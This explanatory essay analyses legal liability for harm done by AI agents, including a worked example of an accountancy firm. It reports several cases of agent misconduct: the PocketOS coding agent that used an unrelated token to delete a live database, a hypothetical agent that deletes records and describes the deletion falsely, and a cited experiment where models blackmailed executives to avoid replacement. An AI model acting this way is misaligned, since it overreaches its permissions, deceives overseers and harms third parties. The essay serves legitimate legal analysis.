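# Who answers in law when a deployer cannot control its AI agent

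## The parties, the legal terms and a worked case

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in the world, such as sending messages, buying goods, deleting files or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. A business that uses an agent for its own purposes is the deployer, and it has usually had no part in training or designing the agent. Another company, the developer, trained the model inside the agent and decided how that model can behave. When the agent harms someone outside both companies, a court may have to decide who pays.

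In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) likens a language model to a copilot, which produces useful content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which can act towards a complex goal with little supervision. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. He asks whether the agent may trade on any platform, whether and how often it must check back with the user, whether it may pass part of the work to other agents, and who should be liable when harm occurs.

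Few legislatures have answered that question directly, so much of the answer has to come from the common law, the rules that judges in England, the United States and many other countries built up case by case long before AI agents existed. Lawyers disagree about how far those rules will apply to AI agents. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. Stanciuc added that experts warned US law may not cover rogue agents, and that Congress was drafting bills. In December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remained, especially for the companies that develop the models.

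### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave a more confident answer on 7 July 2026, when it published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. The 130-page statement explains how the private law of England and Wales, which governs claims between people and companies, applies when AI causes unintended harm. The taskforce is an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Six lawyers wrote the statement: Matthew Lavy KC, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner. They consulted a wider group of academics and practitioners and, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, took public comments between 14 January and 13 February 2026.

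The statement does not bind any court. Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who was part of the expert group, says that it is neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform (Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). The statement matters because courts have cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, and because so few AI cases have reached judgment that a judge looking for guidance will find little else.

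Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), a notice from one drafter's chambers, describes the taskforce's job as promoting the use of English law for new technology. The drafters of the taskforce's legal statement concluded that English law can already deal with AI harms and needs no new liability regime. They may well be right, but a body with that job was unlikely to conclude the opposite.

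The drafters define AI as "a technology that is autonomous", by which they mean that the link between inputs and outputs is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control over the output. An agent has all of these traits to a high degree. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the drafters accept that at higher levels of autonomy courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable without developing the existing rules.

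### From developer to injured third party

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, divides the making and use of an AI system into seven steps. These are collecting and preparing data, training a model on it and making the model available to others, designing the software around the model, fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular job), testing the result, putting the system to use, and monitoring it. One company may take several of these steps, companies may repeat them, and the companies may be in different countries.

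The taskforce sorts the people involved by role instead. It takes its list of roles from *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), a paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The list includes data providers, developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties.

A shorter chain is enough for a question about agents. The developer trains the model. An application builder wraps the model in software, connects it to tools such as email or an accounting ledger, and sells the result. The developer sometimes does this itself. The deployer licenses the product and gives it work. The user is whoever types the instruction, often one of the deployer's employees. The third party comes last and has had no say in any of these steps.

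Each party sees little of the others, as the Law Commission's example of an AI tool for medical diagnosis shows. A healthcare provider orders the tool from a contractor. The contractor obtains a foundation model from its developer and fine-tunes it on data that the healthcare provider and a specialist data firm have prepared. A software company builds the program around the model, and the healthcare provider's staff then use the tool on patients. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that no one in such a chain can see all of it. The AI's provider may not know how a deployer will use the AI, and the deployer may not know how its own users will.

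Most of these companies have contracts with the companies next to them in the chain, and the taskforce expects them to divide losses mainly through those contracts. An application builder can still end up in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle", where it can neither disclaim a liability to its customers nor pass it up to the developer. An injured third party usually has no contract with anyone in the chain, so it needs some other basis for a claim and someone to claim against.

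### Why nobody can sue the agent

Only a legal person can sue or be sued. Legal personality is a bundle of rights and obligations that usually includes the capacity to own property, make contracts and appear in court under one's own name. Human beings and companies have it, and the Law Commission notes that legal systems have given a form of it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI systems do not have legal personality, so a claim over what an agent did must name a human being or company as the defendant.

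In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Kolt quotes the standard American definition, which requires both sides to consent. Software cannot consent, so calling a product an "agent" does not make its deployer a principal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a customer relied on wrong information from the airline's website chatbot, and the airline denied liability for it. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Sookman (2024) reads the decision as confirming a well-established principle. The case is fairly easy compared with one in which an agent does something to a stranger, because the airline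 had put the chatbot on its own site to speak to its own customers.

Legislators could grant AI agents legal personality. The Law Commission lists reasons for doing so: it would fill gaps in liability, it might encourage innovation by shielding developers, and it might even give AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. But developers could then use the agent as a "liability shield", and somebody would have to arrange for the agent to hold money. The second objection looks more serious for an injured third party, because an agent without assets is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages it owes. If the law required someone to fund the agent, legislators would still have to decide whether that should be the developer or the deployer.

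### What a tort is, and four routes to liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The victim usually seeks money, which lawyers call damages, whereas a prosecutor brings a criminal case to punish. Contract duties bind the people who made the agreement, so a third party has to rely on tort law, which can impose duties between strangers.

If nobody was at fault, the loss generally stays with whoever suffered it. The victim needs a legal ground to shift it to someone else.

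The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove all four of its elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant fell below the standard that duty required, this failure caused the loss, and loss of this kind was foreseeable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it had passed a very large number of tests. Injury was still foreseeable, since even a very small risk can count. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they did not breach their duty and owe the child no damages, even though everyone agrees that the robot caused the injury.

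Strict liability removes that obstacle because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the makers' careful testing would not defeat the claim. The claimant must still show that the harm came from the thing or activity the strict rule covers. Common-law judges have reserved such rules for special cases, such as some dangerous animals and, in the United States, abnormally dangerous activities. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes abnormally dangerous activities as unusual ones that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care.

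Vicarious liability makes a defendant pay for someone else's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard example is an employer who must pay when an employee injures someone in the course of the job. The rule is strict in that the employer need not have done anything wrong. But the employee must have committed a tort, and software that is not a legal person does not obviously qualify as a wrongdoer.

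Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, not that the maker was careless. *Insuring emerging risks* explains that in the United States, commercial sellers are strictly liable for injuries from foreseeable uses of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. Claims against a distant manufacturer originally relied on negligence. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, British judges accepted that a producer could owe a duty to a consumer with whom it had never dealt. European countries added strict liability from the 1980s. According to the Law Commission, this was partly to place responsibility on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. It is also unclear whether an AI agent is a "product"; in England, software on its own probably is not.

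### The accountancy firm and the deleted records

A small accountancy firm licenses an AI agent and tells it to reconcile invoices with the payments in the books. An error blocks the job. To clear the error, the agent uses a credential it has come across, such as a password or digital key, and deletes a supplier's records. The supplier loses $1,000,000.

The firm chose the task and the permissions, and it could have switched the agent off at any time. It could not inspect the model or retrain it. Nothing in its instructions asked for the deletion. Assume that no contract gives the supplier a claim for its loss, so that it has to sue in tort, and assume that deleted records are something for which it can in principle recover. (That is a simplification. Courts are slower to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss than for damaged property.)

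Behaviour of this kind is plausible. The Law Commission describes an experiment published in June 2025 by the AI developer Anthropic. The researchers placed 16 models in a fictional company, gave them access to email and sensitive information, and then threatened to replace them or changed the company's goals. Some of the models blackmailed executives or leaked secrets to competitors, even when expressly told not to. The researchers had staged the situation, so the result is weak evidence of how often such things happen in real offices. But it suggests that even if the accountancy firm had written "do not touch anyone else's records" into its instructions, it would have had no guarantee that the agent would obey.

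### Control in two places

Judges and legislators tend to hold liable whoever has control. The Law Commission lists the ability to control or prevent the harm as one factor in deciding who owes a duty of care. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea in criminal law. According to a policy brief from interface, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives in self-driving mode, and responsibility passes to the company behind the vehicle or its software. This works because the person has handed over all of the driving while that mode is on.

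The accountancy firm had only part of the control, and it handed that part over. Control is split in the same way in the Law Commission's medical example. The healthcare provider has immediate control over the tool because it can stop using it, but may have had little control over its design. The supplier can therefore expect two good answers to its claim, both of them true. The firm will reply that it used a bookkeeping product for bookkeeping and could not have discovered that the model would treat a stray credential as a way round an error. The developer will reply that it had never heard of the supplier, did not set the permissions, and was not there to switch the agent off. If there is an application builder, it can blame both the firm and the developer.

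Each defendant may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the agent's own unpredictable act broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the loss. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact way it comes about. With systems known for surprising behaviour, the Law Commission remarks that "unexpected outcomes are expected". It also asks whether every harm from such a system would then count as foreseeable, which would leave the requirement with almost no effect. The taskforce thinks it highly likely that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The accountancy firm's position depends on whether the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, which the taskforce's wording leaves open.

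A Californian statute, AB 316, has a similar limit. Srinivasan (2026) takes from it the principle that humans cannot disclaim responsibility by pointing to an AI system's autonomy. Under that principle, the firm and the developer can still blame each other, though not the machine. Srinivasan wants legislators to add rules for sharing liability when agents from several developers act together, such as making each developer liable in proportion to its fault.

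To show whose failure caused the deletion, the supplier may also have to show why the agent did it. Even the people who build these models often cannot explain a particular output. Expert witnesses are expensive, and the developer may protect the technical details as trade secrets. The firm is the easiest party for the supplier to identify, but it may know no more about the model than the supplier does.

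The Law Commission calls the possible result a "liability gap", a harm for which no person is liable. It adds that such gaps also exist without AI, and that a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. On these facts, it is hard to see what purpose leaving the gap open would serve. If both defences succeed, the supplier bears the whole $1,000,000 loss, although it is the only party that could neither have changed the model nor switched the agent off.

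## What a deployer can control, and what negligence law asks of it

The accountancy firm's best answer to the supplier is that it had no control over the model. The firm had no control over how the developer built the model, but it had much more control over what it did with the model afterwards. Control over an AI agent has three layers.

| Layer | What it includes | Who holds it in the worked case |
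|---|---|---|
| Design | Training, the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its output), built-in limits | The developer |
| Configuration | The task, the written instructions, the connected tools, the files and credentials within reach | The application builder for the default settings, the firm for the rest |
| Operation | Watching the agent work, approving its actions, stopping it | The firm |

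A harmful act can depend on several companies' choices. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, imagines an employee who asks an agent to help with a customer's complaint and wants only a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application builder has set it to send messages without asking. If the agent then emails private information to someone, no single instruction explains what happened. Brinsa divides control by party, among developer, deployer and user. For a negligence claim, it is more useful to divide control by activity, because the court will look at what each defendant did. A deployer that switches off the builder's confirmation prompt has taken over that part of the configuration.

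### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it came across a credential that did not match. It searched for another and found an access token, a kind of digital key, in an unrelated file. It used the token to order Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and its backups, which were on the same volume.

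PocketOS had made most of the choices in the configuration layer. It had picked the most expensive tier of model, written safety rules for the project, created the token, and left it in a file that the agent could read. Crane says that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and would never have stored it if it had known that the token could delete volumes.

Railway disputes part of this. Crane says every Railway token carried full powers. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access possible. Both men have a stake in the answer, but they agree that the process of creating a token did not make its reach obvious. Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. The route the agent used had no such delay, though Railway has since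 added one. A Railway employee, replying to another customer in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), pointed out that the documentation for that route warned of permanent deletion.

The agent afterwards produced a text listing the rules it had broken, which many reports called a confession. The text is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model asked to explain itself will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. It is more useful as a record of the instructions. The rule it quoted about destruction prohibited irreversible "git commands", meaning commands to the program that tracks versions of code, so it did not cover a command to a cloud host. PocketOS may also have had broader rules, but a model can break any written rule, whereas a token without permission to delete would have stopped it.

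The rental firms found out on Saturday morning, when customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that he confirmed on the Monday that the missing data had been recovered. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than it first looked, though the firms had still lost working time. The firms had contracts with PocketOS, but a traveller who arrived to find no booking did not, and would be in much the same legal position as the supplier in the worked case.

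### Whether the deployer owes a duty

The duty of care is easy to establish under California law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) restates the general rule in the state's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Running an agent on the firm's own accounts and computers fits that description fairly easily.

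English judges are more cautious and compare a new situation with ones in which earlier courts found a duty. A helpful comparison is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which the House of Lords had to assume that officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unsupervised, and that the boys escaped and damaged a yacht. The judges held that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because they had charge of the boys and damage to nearby boats was a likely result of letting them escape. The officers had not formed the boys' characters and could not change them overnight, but the claim concerned only supervision, which the officers could control.

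In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* the duty was simpler, because the claimant was a customer. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on a statement by the airline's chatbot that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline did not accept applications after travel. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, the branch of negligence covering careless false statements. He held that a company providing a service to a consumer must take reasonable care to give the consumer accurate information. He found that Air Canada had not done so and ordered it to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

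The tribunal found Air Canada careless on little evidence. The airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers did not name any test or check that it had skipped. The chatbot contradicted another page of the same website, and the airline could not explain why customers should have trusted the page over the chatbot. Judges probably won't reason like this about every agent. If they did, a deployer would lose almost whenever its agent made a mistake, and negligence would come close to strict liability. This was a small claim in which Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented the airline. A defendant with $1,000,000 at stake would bring evidence of its testing, and the parties would argue about whether the testing was good enough.

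### The Hand test and the agent's permissions

A defendant breaches its duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done in its position. Inexperience does not lower that standard. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. The accountancy firm's ignorance of access tokens is therefore a weak defence if a reasonably competent business running an agent would have learned about them.

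American judges sometimes set out the question of breach as a comparison of costs. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been looking after it was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

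B < P × L

For a precaution that reduces a risk without removing it, *P* has to be the amount by which the probability falls.

Suppose that the accountancy firm gave its agent the run of the office network. Confining the agent to the invoice folder and the ledger would have cost $2,000 a year in setting up and inconvenience. With a loss of $1,000,000, that is worth doing if it lowers the yearly chance of a deletion by more than 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. Say that it lowers the chance from 1% to 0.1%. The fall of 0.9 percentage points is worth $9,000 a year, which is well over $2,000, so a firm that does not narrow the permissions is careless. (All of these figures except the $1,000,000 are invented for the example.)

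The same calculation shows which precautions the firm can skip. If the agent takes 40,000 actions a year and an employee on $60 an hour needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approving them all would cost $20,000. Once the firm has narrowed the agent's permissions, the remaining 0.1% chance of harm represents an expected loss of only $1,000, so the law doesn't require approval of every action. Checking only the deletions, at 200 a year and a minute each, would cost $200. If that cut the remaining chance from 0.1% to 0.02%, it would reduce the expected loss by $800, so the firm should do it.

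Real cases are rarely this neat, mainly because nobody has reliable figures for how often agents do such things. A judge also has to count every kind of harm that a precaution would prevent, not just the harm that occurred. English judges consider the same things without a formula, and one of their cases suggests that a claimant often doesn't need a good estimate of *P*. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney Harbour, where it later caught fire. The chance of a fire had been small, but stopping the leak would have cost nothing. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for New South Wales, held that a reasonable engineer would not have ignored even a small risk that was so easy to remove. A deployer can take an unneeded credential out of an agent's reach almost as easily.

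The firm might also argue that everyone gives agents wide access. Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), where tugs without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied such radios at the time, but Hand held these tugs' owners at fault because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Choosing, configuring and supervising

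A business that cannot see inside a model can still choose it badly. It can read published test results and reports of earlier accidents, and it can decide that an agent is unsuitable for a particular job. Crane anticipates the criticism that PocketOS should have used a better model, and replies that it was paying for the best. This partly answers the criticism, but a very capable model can still be hard to control. Crane also lists earlier failures by Cursor. He writes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the feature meant to hold the agent to planning. An agent had gone on running commands even though its user had typed that it should run nothing. Crane uses the list against Cursor, but a rental firm's lawyer could also use it against PocketOS, which was relying on the same product four months later.

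Most deployers will be easiest to criticise for their configuration choices, because they make these themselves and the choices leave traces. In a claim against PocketOS, the token would be contestable, since even the company's host concedes that the token's reach was unclear. The backups look harder to defend. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere that it could restore. Keeping a separate backup is an old and cheap precaution against many accidents unrelated to AI, so a claimant who relied on the failure to keep one would need to say little about the model.

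Supervision is harder to judge. PocketOS, like the accountancy firm, could in principle have stopped its agent at any moment, but the deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read, understand and interrupt it. For fast, irreversible actions, the operational control that matters is approval beforehand. An employee who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them, so a reasonable deployer would require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage. Watching the agent is more useful where harm builds up slowly, as when it sends the wrong invoice to one customer after another.

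### What the carelessness caused

To hold the firm liable, the supplier must also show that the loss would not have happened without the firm's carelessness. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968), a doctor negligently failed to see a man who had been poisoned, but the hospital was not liable for his death because proper treatment would have come too late to save him.

The same could be true in the worked case. If the agent found the supplier's credential in a forgotten folder on the office network, confining the agent to the invoice folder would have prevented the deletion, and the firm's lax permissions were a cause of it. But if the supplier had emailed the credential with an invoice, and an employee had saved both in the invoice folder, the agent would have found the credential even if the firm had confined it to that folder. The supplier would then need to rely on a different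 failure, such as the lack of any check on deletions.

The firm also cannot easily argue that the agent's own act broke the chain of causation if the precaution was meant to prevent that act. The reason for keeping powerful credentials away from an agent is that it might use them. In *Dorset Yacht*, the boys' choice to do the damage did not defeat the claim against the Home Office, because the purpose of guarding them was to stop them from doing such things.

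### Foreseeable in kind, not in detail

The rule that harm need only be foreseeable in kind helped the claimant in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy went into the tent, a lamp fell down the hole, and an unlikely explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

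A year later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner* the other way. A cover slipped into a bath of very hot liquid at a factory. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover sank without splashing anyone and then reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, and together the cases show how much the outcome depends on how the harm is described. The accountancy firm will describe a bookkeeping agent that wiped a supplier's records to get rid of an invoice error, which sounds bizarre. The supplier will describe a loss of data caused by an agent using access that nobody meant it to use. The supplier's description is closer to the reasoning in *Hughes*, which a higher court decided.

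Judges assess foreseeability by what people knew, or should have known, when the accident happened. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant seeped into ampoules of anaesthetic through invisible cracks and paralysed two patients. The hospital was not liable, because nobody knew of that danger at the time of the operations. PocketOS can rely on this rule to some extent. An accountancy firm whose agent does the same thing in December 2026 will find the rule much harder to rely on, because there will have been months of news reports about an agent that picked up a stray credential and deleted a company's data.

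### California's bar on blaming the agent

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a claimant blames for a harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The legislators did this as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, and gave *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt. But the separate-entity argument was Rivers's interpretation of the airline's case. Air Canada itself made the odder argument that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", apparently including human ones.

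Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis of the bill, records amendments of 2 September 2025 that clarified how the bill affects other defences and evidence. The final text lets a defendant present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill would not make this easier.

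So in California the accountancy firm could still argue that no reasonable business would have foreseen what the agent did. That argument is hard to separate from the barred one, because "the model did something nobody could have predicted" is a claim about both autonomy and foreseeability. Read sensibly, the statute would bar the firm from using the agent's autonomy as a defence in itself, but would allow evidence about what the firm knew and what it did about it. On that reading, the statute changes little for a careless deployer and nothing for a careful one.

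### The FTC chair's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar line at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Brinsa reports that he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reports that Ferguson saw anthropomorphic language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) interprets the remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents as well as those that build them.

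The comparison with a tool works best when the agent has followed instructions. Ferguson said that where AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. But nobody told the agent to delete anything at PocketOS or in the worked case. Brinsa answers that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but used only the access people had given it. This is a better argument than the tool comparison, and it returns to the question of whether giving the agent that access was careless.

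The remarks are also not law, as no court decision or statute supports them. The FTC enforces its own legislation against unfair and deceptive business practices, and the supplier could not sue under it. The remarks may matter more for evidence. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs that record who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were in force. Either the deployer or a claimant can use such logs to prove whether the deployer was careful.

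### When the deployer has done everything

Suppose, finally, that the accountancy firm was careful. It chose a well-tested product, confined the agent to the invoice folder and the ledger, and had an employee check every deletion. The credential was in the supplier's own email, which had been saved with the invoice. The agent described the deletion as the removal of duplicate entries, and the employee, who had no reason to doubt this, approved it. The supplier has lost $1,000,000, but the firm has not been negligent.

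On the invented figures above, a careful firm still has a 0.02% chance of such a deletion each year. That is an expected loss of $200, so the firm need not take any further precaution that costs more than $200. The risk is negligible to one firm, but if 100,000 firms use similar agents with equal care, there will be about 20 deletions and $20 million of losses a year. The suppliers will have no claim in negligence against any of the firms.

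Hacking laws are unlikely to help the supplier. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on rogue AI that the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally and fits agents badly. The firm did not intend any such access. The supplier might show that the developer was careless in the design layer, but that would be a separate and harder claim. To recover from the firm, the supplier needs a rule that makes defendants liable even when they were not careless.

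## The rule for keepers of animals

The common law already has a rule of that kind for harm done by animals. An animal can do damage through its own behaviour, but nobody can sue it, so the victim of a dog bite sues the keeper, the person who owns the dog or has charge of it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs because the law treats both as objects that can injure people but cannot bear responsibility.

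In *May v Burdett* (1846), a pet monkey had bitten someone. The claimant alleged that the owner knew the monkey tended to bite, but did not allege that the owner had secured it carelessly. The judges allowed the claim because, in their view, it was wrong to keep an animal known to bite, however well it was secured. Lawyers call the owner's knowledge scienter, from the Latin for "knowingly".

The rule suits AI agents because the monkey's owner was in much the same position as a deployer. The owner had not designed the monkey, could not see what it was thinking, and could train it only up to a point. But the owner had chosen to keep it, and decided where it lived and who came near it. The accountancy firm, not the supplier, made similar choices about its agent.

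In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), a House of Lords case about an escaped horse, Lord Nicholls set out the policy arguments on both sides. One is that people who choose to keep an animal knowing its dangers should pay for the harm it does. The other is that everyone has to accept the ordinary risks of commonly kept animals as part of the "normal give and take of life". The second argument is weak against a supplier that uses no agents, because the supplier bears the risk and gets nothing in return. It will become stronger as more businesses use agents that act on each other's records.

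### Who the keeper is

In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the judge-made rule with a statutory one, which courts apply in steps. The claimant must first identify a keeper. A keeper is anyone who owns or possesses the animal, or the head of a household in which a child under 16 owns or possesses it.

An animal can have several keepers at once. Mulheron (2016), in *Liability for animals*, gives the example of *Flack v Hudson*, in which an owner arranged for another woman to exercise her horse. When a tractor approached, the horse bolted and threw the rider, who died. Both women were keepers, and the rider's estate could sue the owner.

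A person who gives up an animal remains its keeper until someone else becomes its keeper. A person who takes in a stray to return it, or to stop it doing damage, does not become its keeper just by doing that. Both rules would work well for software. A firm that forgot about an agent on an old server would still be liable for it, and a security company that isolated the agent would not take over that liability.

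The accountancy firm is the natural choice of keeper, since it put the agent to work and could switch it off. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes a new law modelled on the Animals Act, with the user as keeper. But the firm fits that role imperfectly, because it does not own the model and, if the developer runs the model on its own servers, does not really possess it either.

### Dangerous species

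Once the claimant has found a keeper, the court classifies the species. A species is dangerous under the Act if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its fully grown animals are normally either likely to do severe damage unless restrained, or likely to do severe damage if they do any. A tiger meets both conditions. A horse can do severe damage, but horses are commonly domesticated in Britain, so the horse is not a dangerous species.

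The keeper of a tiger is liable for any damage it causes, however good the cage was and whether or not the keeper knew that tigers are dangerous. Such claims are rare, and Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* gives a zoo visitor and an escaped lion as the typical example.

The classification depends on the species, not the individual animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a circus elephant chased a dog, damaged a booth and injured a woman who worked there. The elephant was tame, and the dog should not have been at the circus. The circus was still liable, because elephants as a class are wild animals. The case predates the Act, which keeps the same approach.

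American law is similar. Under section 22 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, the owner or possessor of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it does. A wild animal is one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely, unless restrained, to injure someone. According to vLex's *Section 12.54 Strict Liability* (2016), a Missouri court in 1857 quoted a passage from Hale under which the owner of an escaped animal was liable "though he uses his diligence to keep them up".

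### Tame animals and the keeper's knowledge

For any other species, including dogs, horses and cattle, the claimant has to prove three more things under the English Act:

- The damage was of a kind that this animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal did cause it.
- The danger came from a characteristic that is not normal in the species, or that is normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
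- The keeper knew of that characteristic.

The wording about particular circumstances decided *Mirvahedy*. In August 1996, three frightened horses in a field in Devon pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to a main road, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected his claim that the keepers, Andrew and Susan Henley, had fenced the field carelessly. The House of Lords held by three votes to two that the Henleys were liable even though they had taken reasonable care. Horses do not normally crash through fences, but any horse might do so in the particular circumstance of great alarm, and the Henleys knew this.

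Lord Scott dissented and would have limited strict liability to abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew the particular animal had. Section 23 of the American Restatement is closer to his view. It makes an owner strictly liable only for dangerous tendencies that are abnormal for the animal's category, and only if the owner knows or has reason to know of them. The Henleys would probably have won under that rule, because their horses were ordinary.

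English law is stricter about proof of knowledge. Mulheron explains that the keeper must actually have known of the characteristic, not merely have had reason to find out. But it is enough to know that animals of that species can have it. In *Welsh v Stokes*, a docile horse reared for the first time anyone could remember and fell on its rider. The keepers were liable because, as experienced horse people, they knew that any horse of its kind could rear.

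### The defences

A keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's own fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Trespassers usually cannot recover damages either, unless the keeper was using the animal as a guard and this was unreasonable. If the victim was only partly at fault, the court reduces the damages.

The list does not include the act of an outsider. This matters for AI agents because attackers can hide instructions in an email or web page for an agent to read and follow, a technique called prompt injection. A careful deployer sued in negligence could blame the attacker, but that would be harder under the rule for keepers. In *Behrens*, the circus could not escape liability by blaming whoever had brought the dog.

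### If agents are a dangerous species

Suppose a legislature or court applied these rules to AI agents, and consider the version of the accountancy example in which the firm was careful and is not liable to the supplier in negligence.

If the law treats agents as a dangerous species, the supplier has to prove only that the firm was the agent's keeper and that the agent caused the loss. The firm's precautions are irrelevant, and so is the reason for the deletion, which the supplier would have struggled to discover. This helps the supplier when records of what happened are poor. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours deciding liability by examining how the human and the AI system worked together, but accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how they did.

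The firm would still have a partial defence. In the careful version of the story, the supplier had emailed its own credential to the firm. If the judge thought this was careless and put the supplier's share of the blame at 20%, the firm would pay $800,000 instead of $1,000,000. The supplier did not accept the risk, because it probably did not know that an agent would read its emails.

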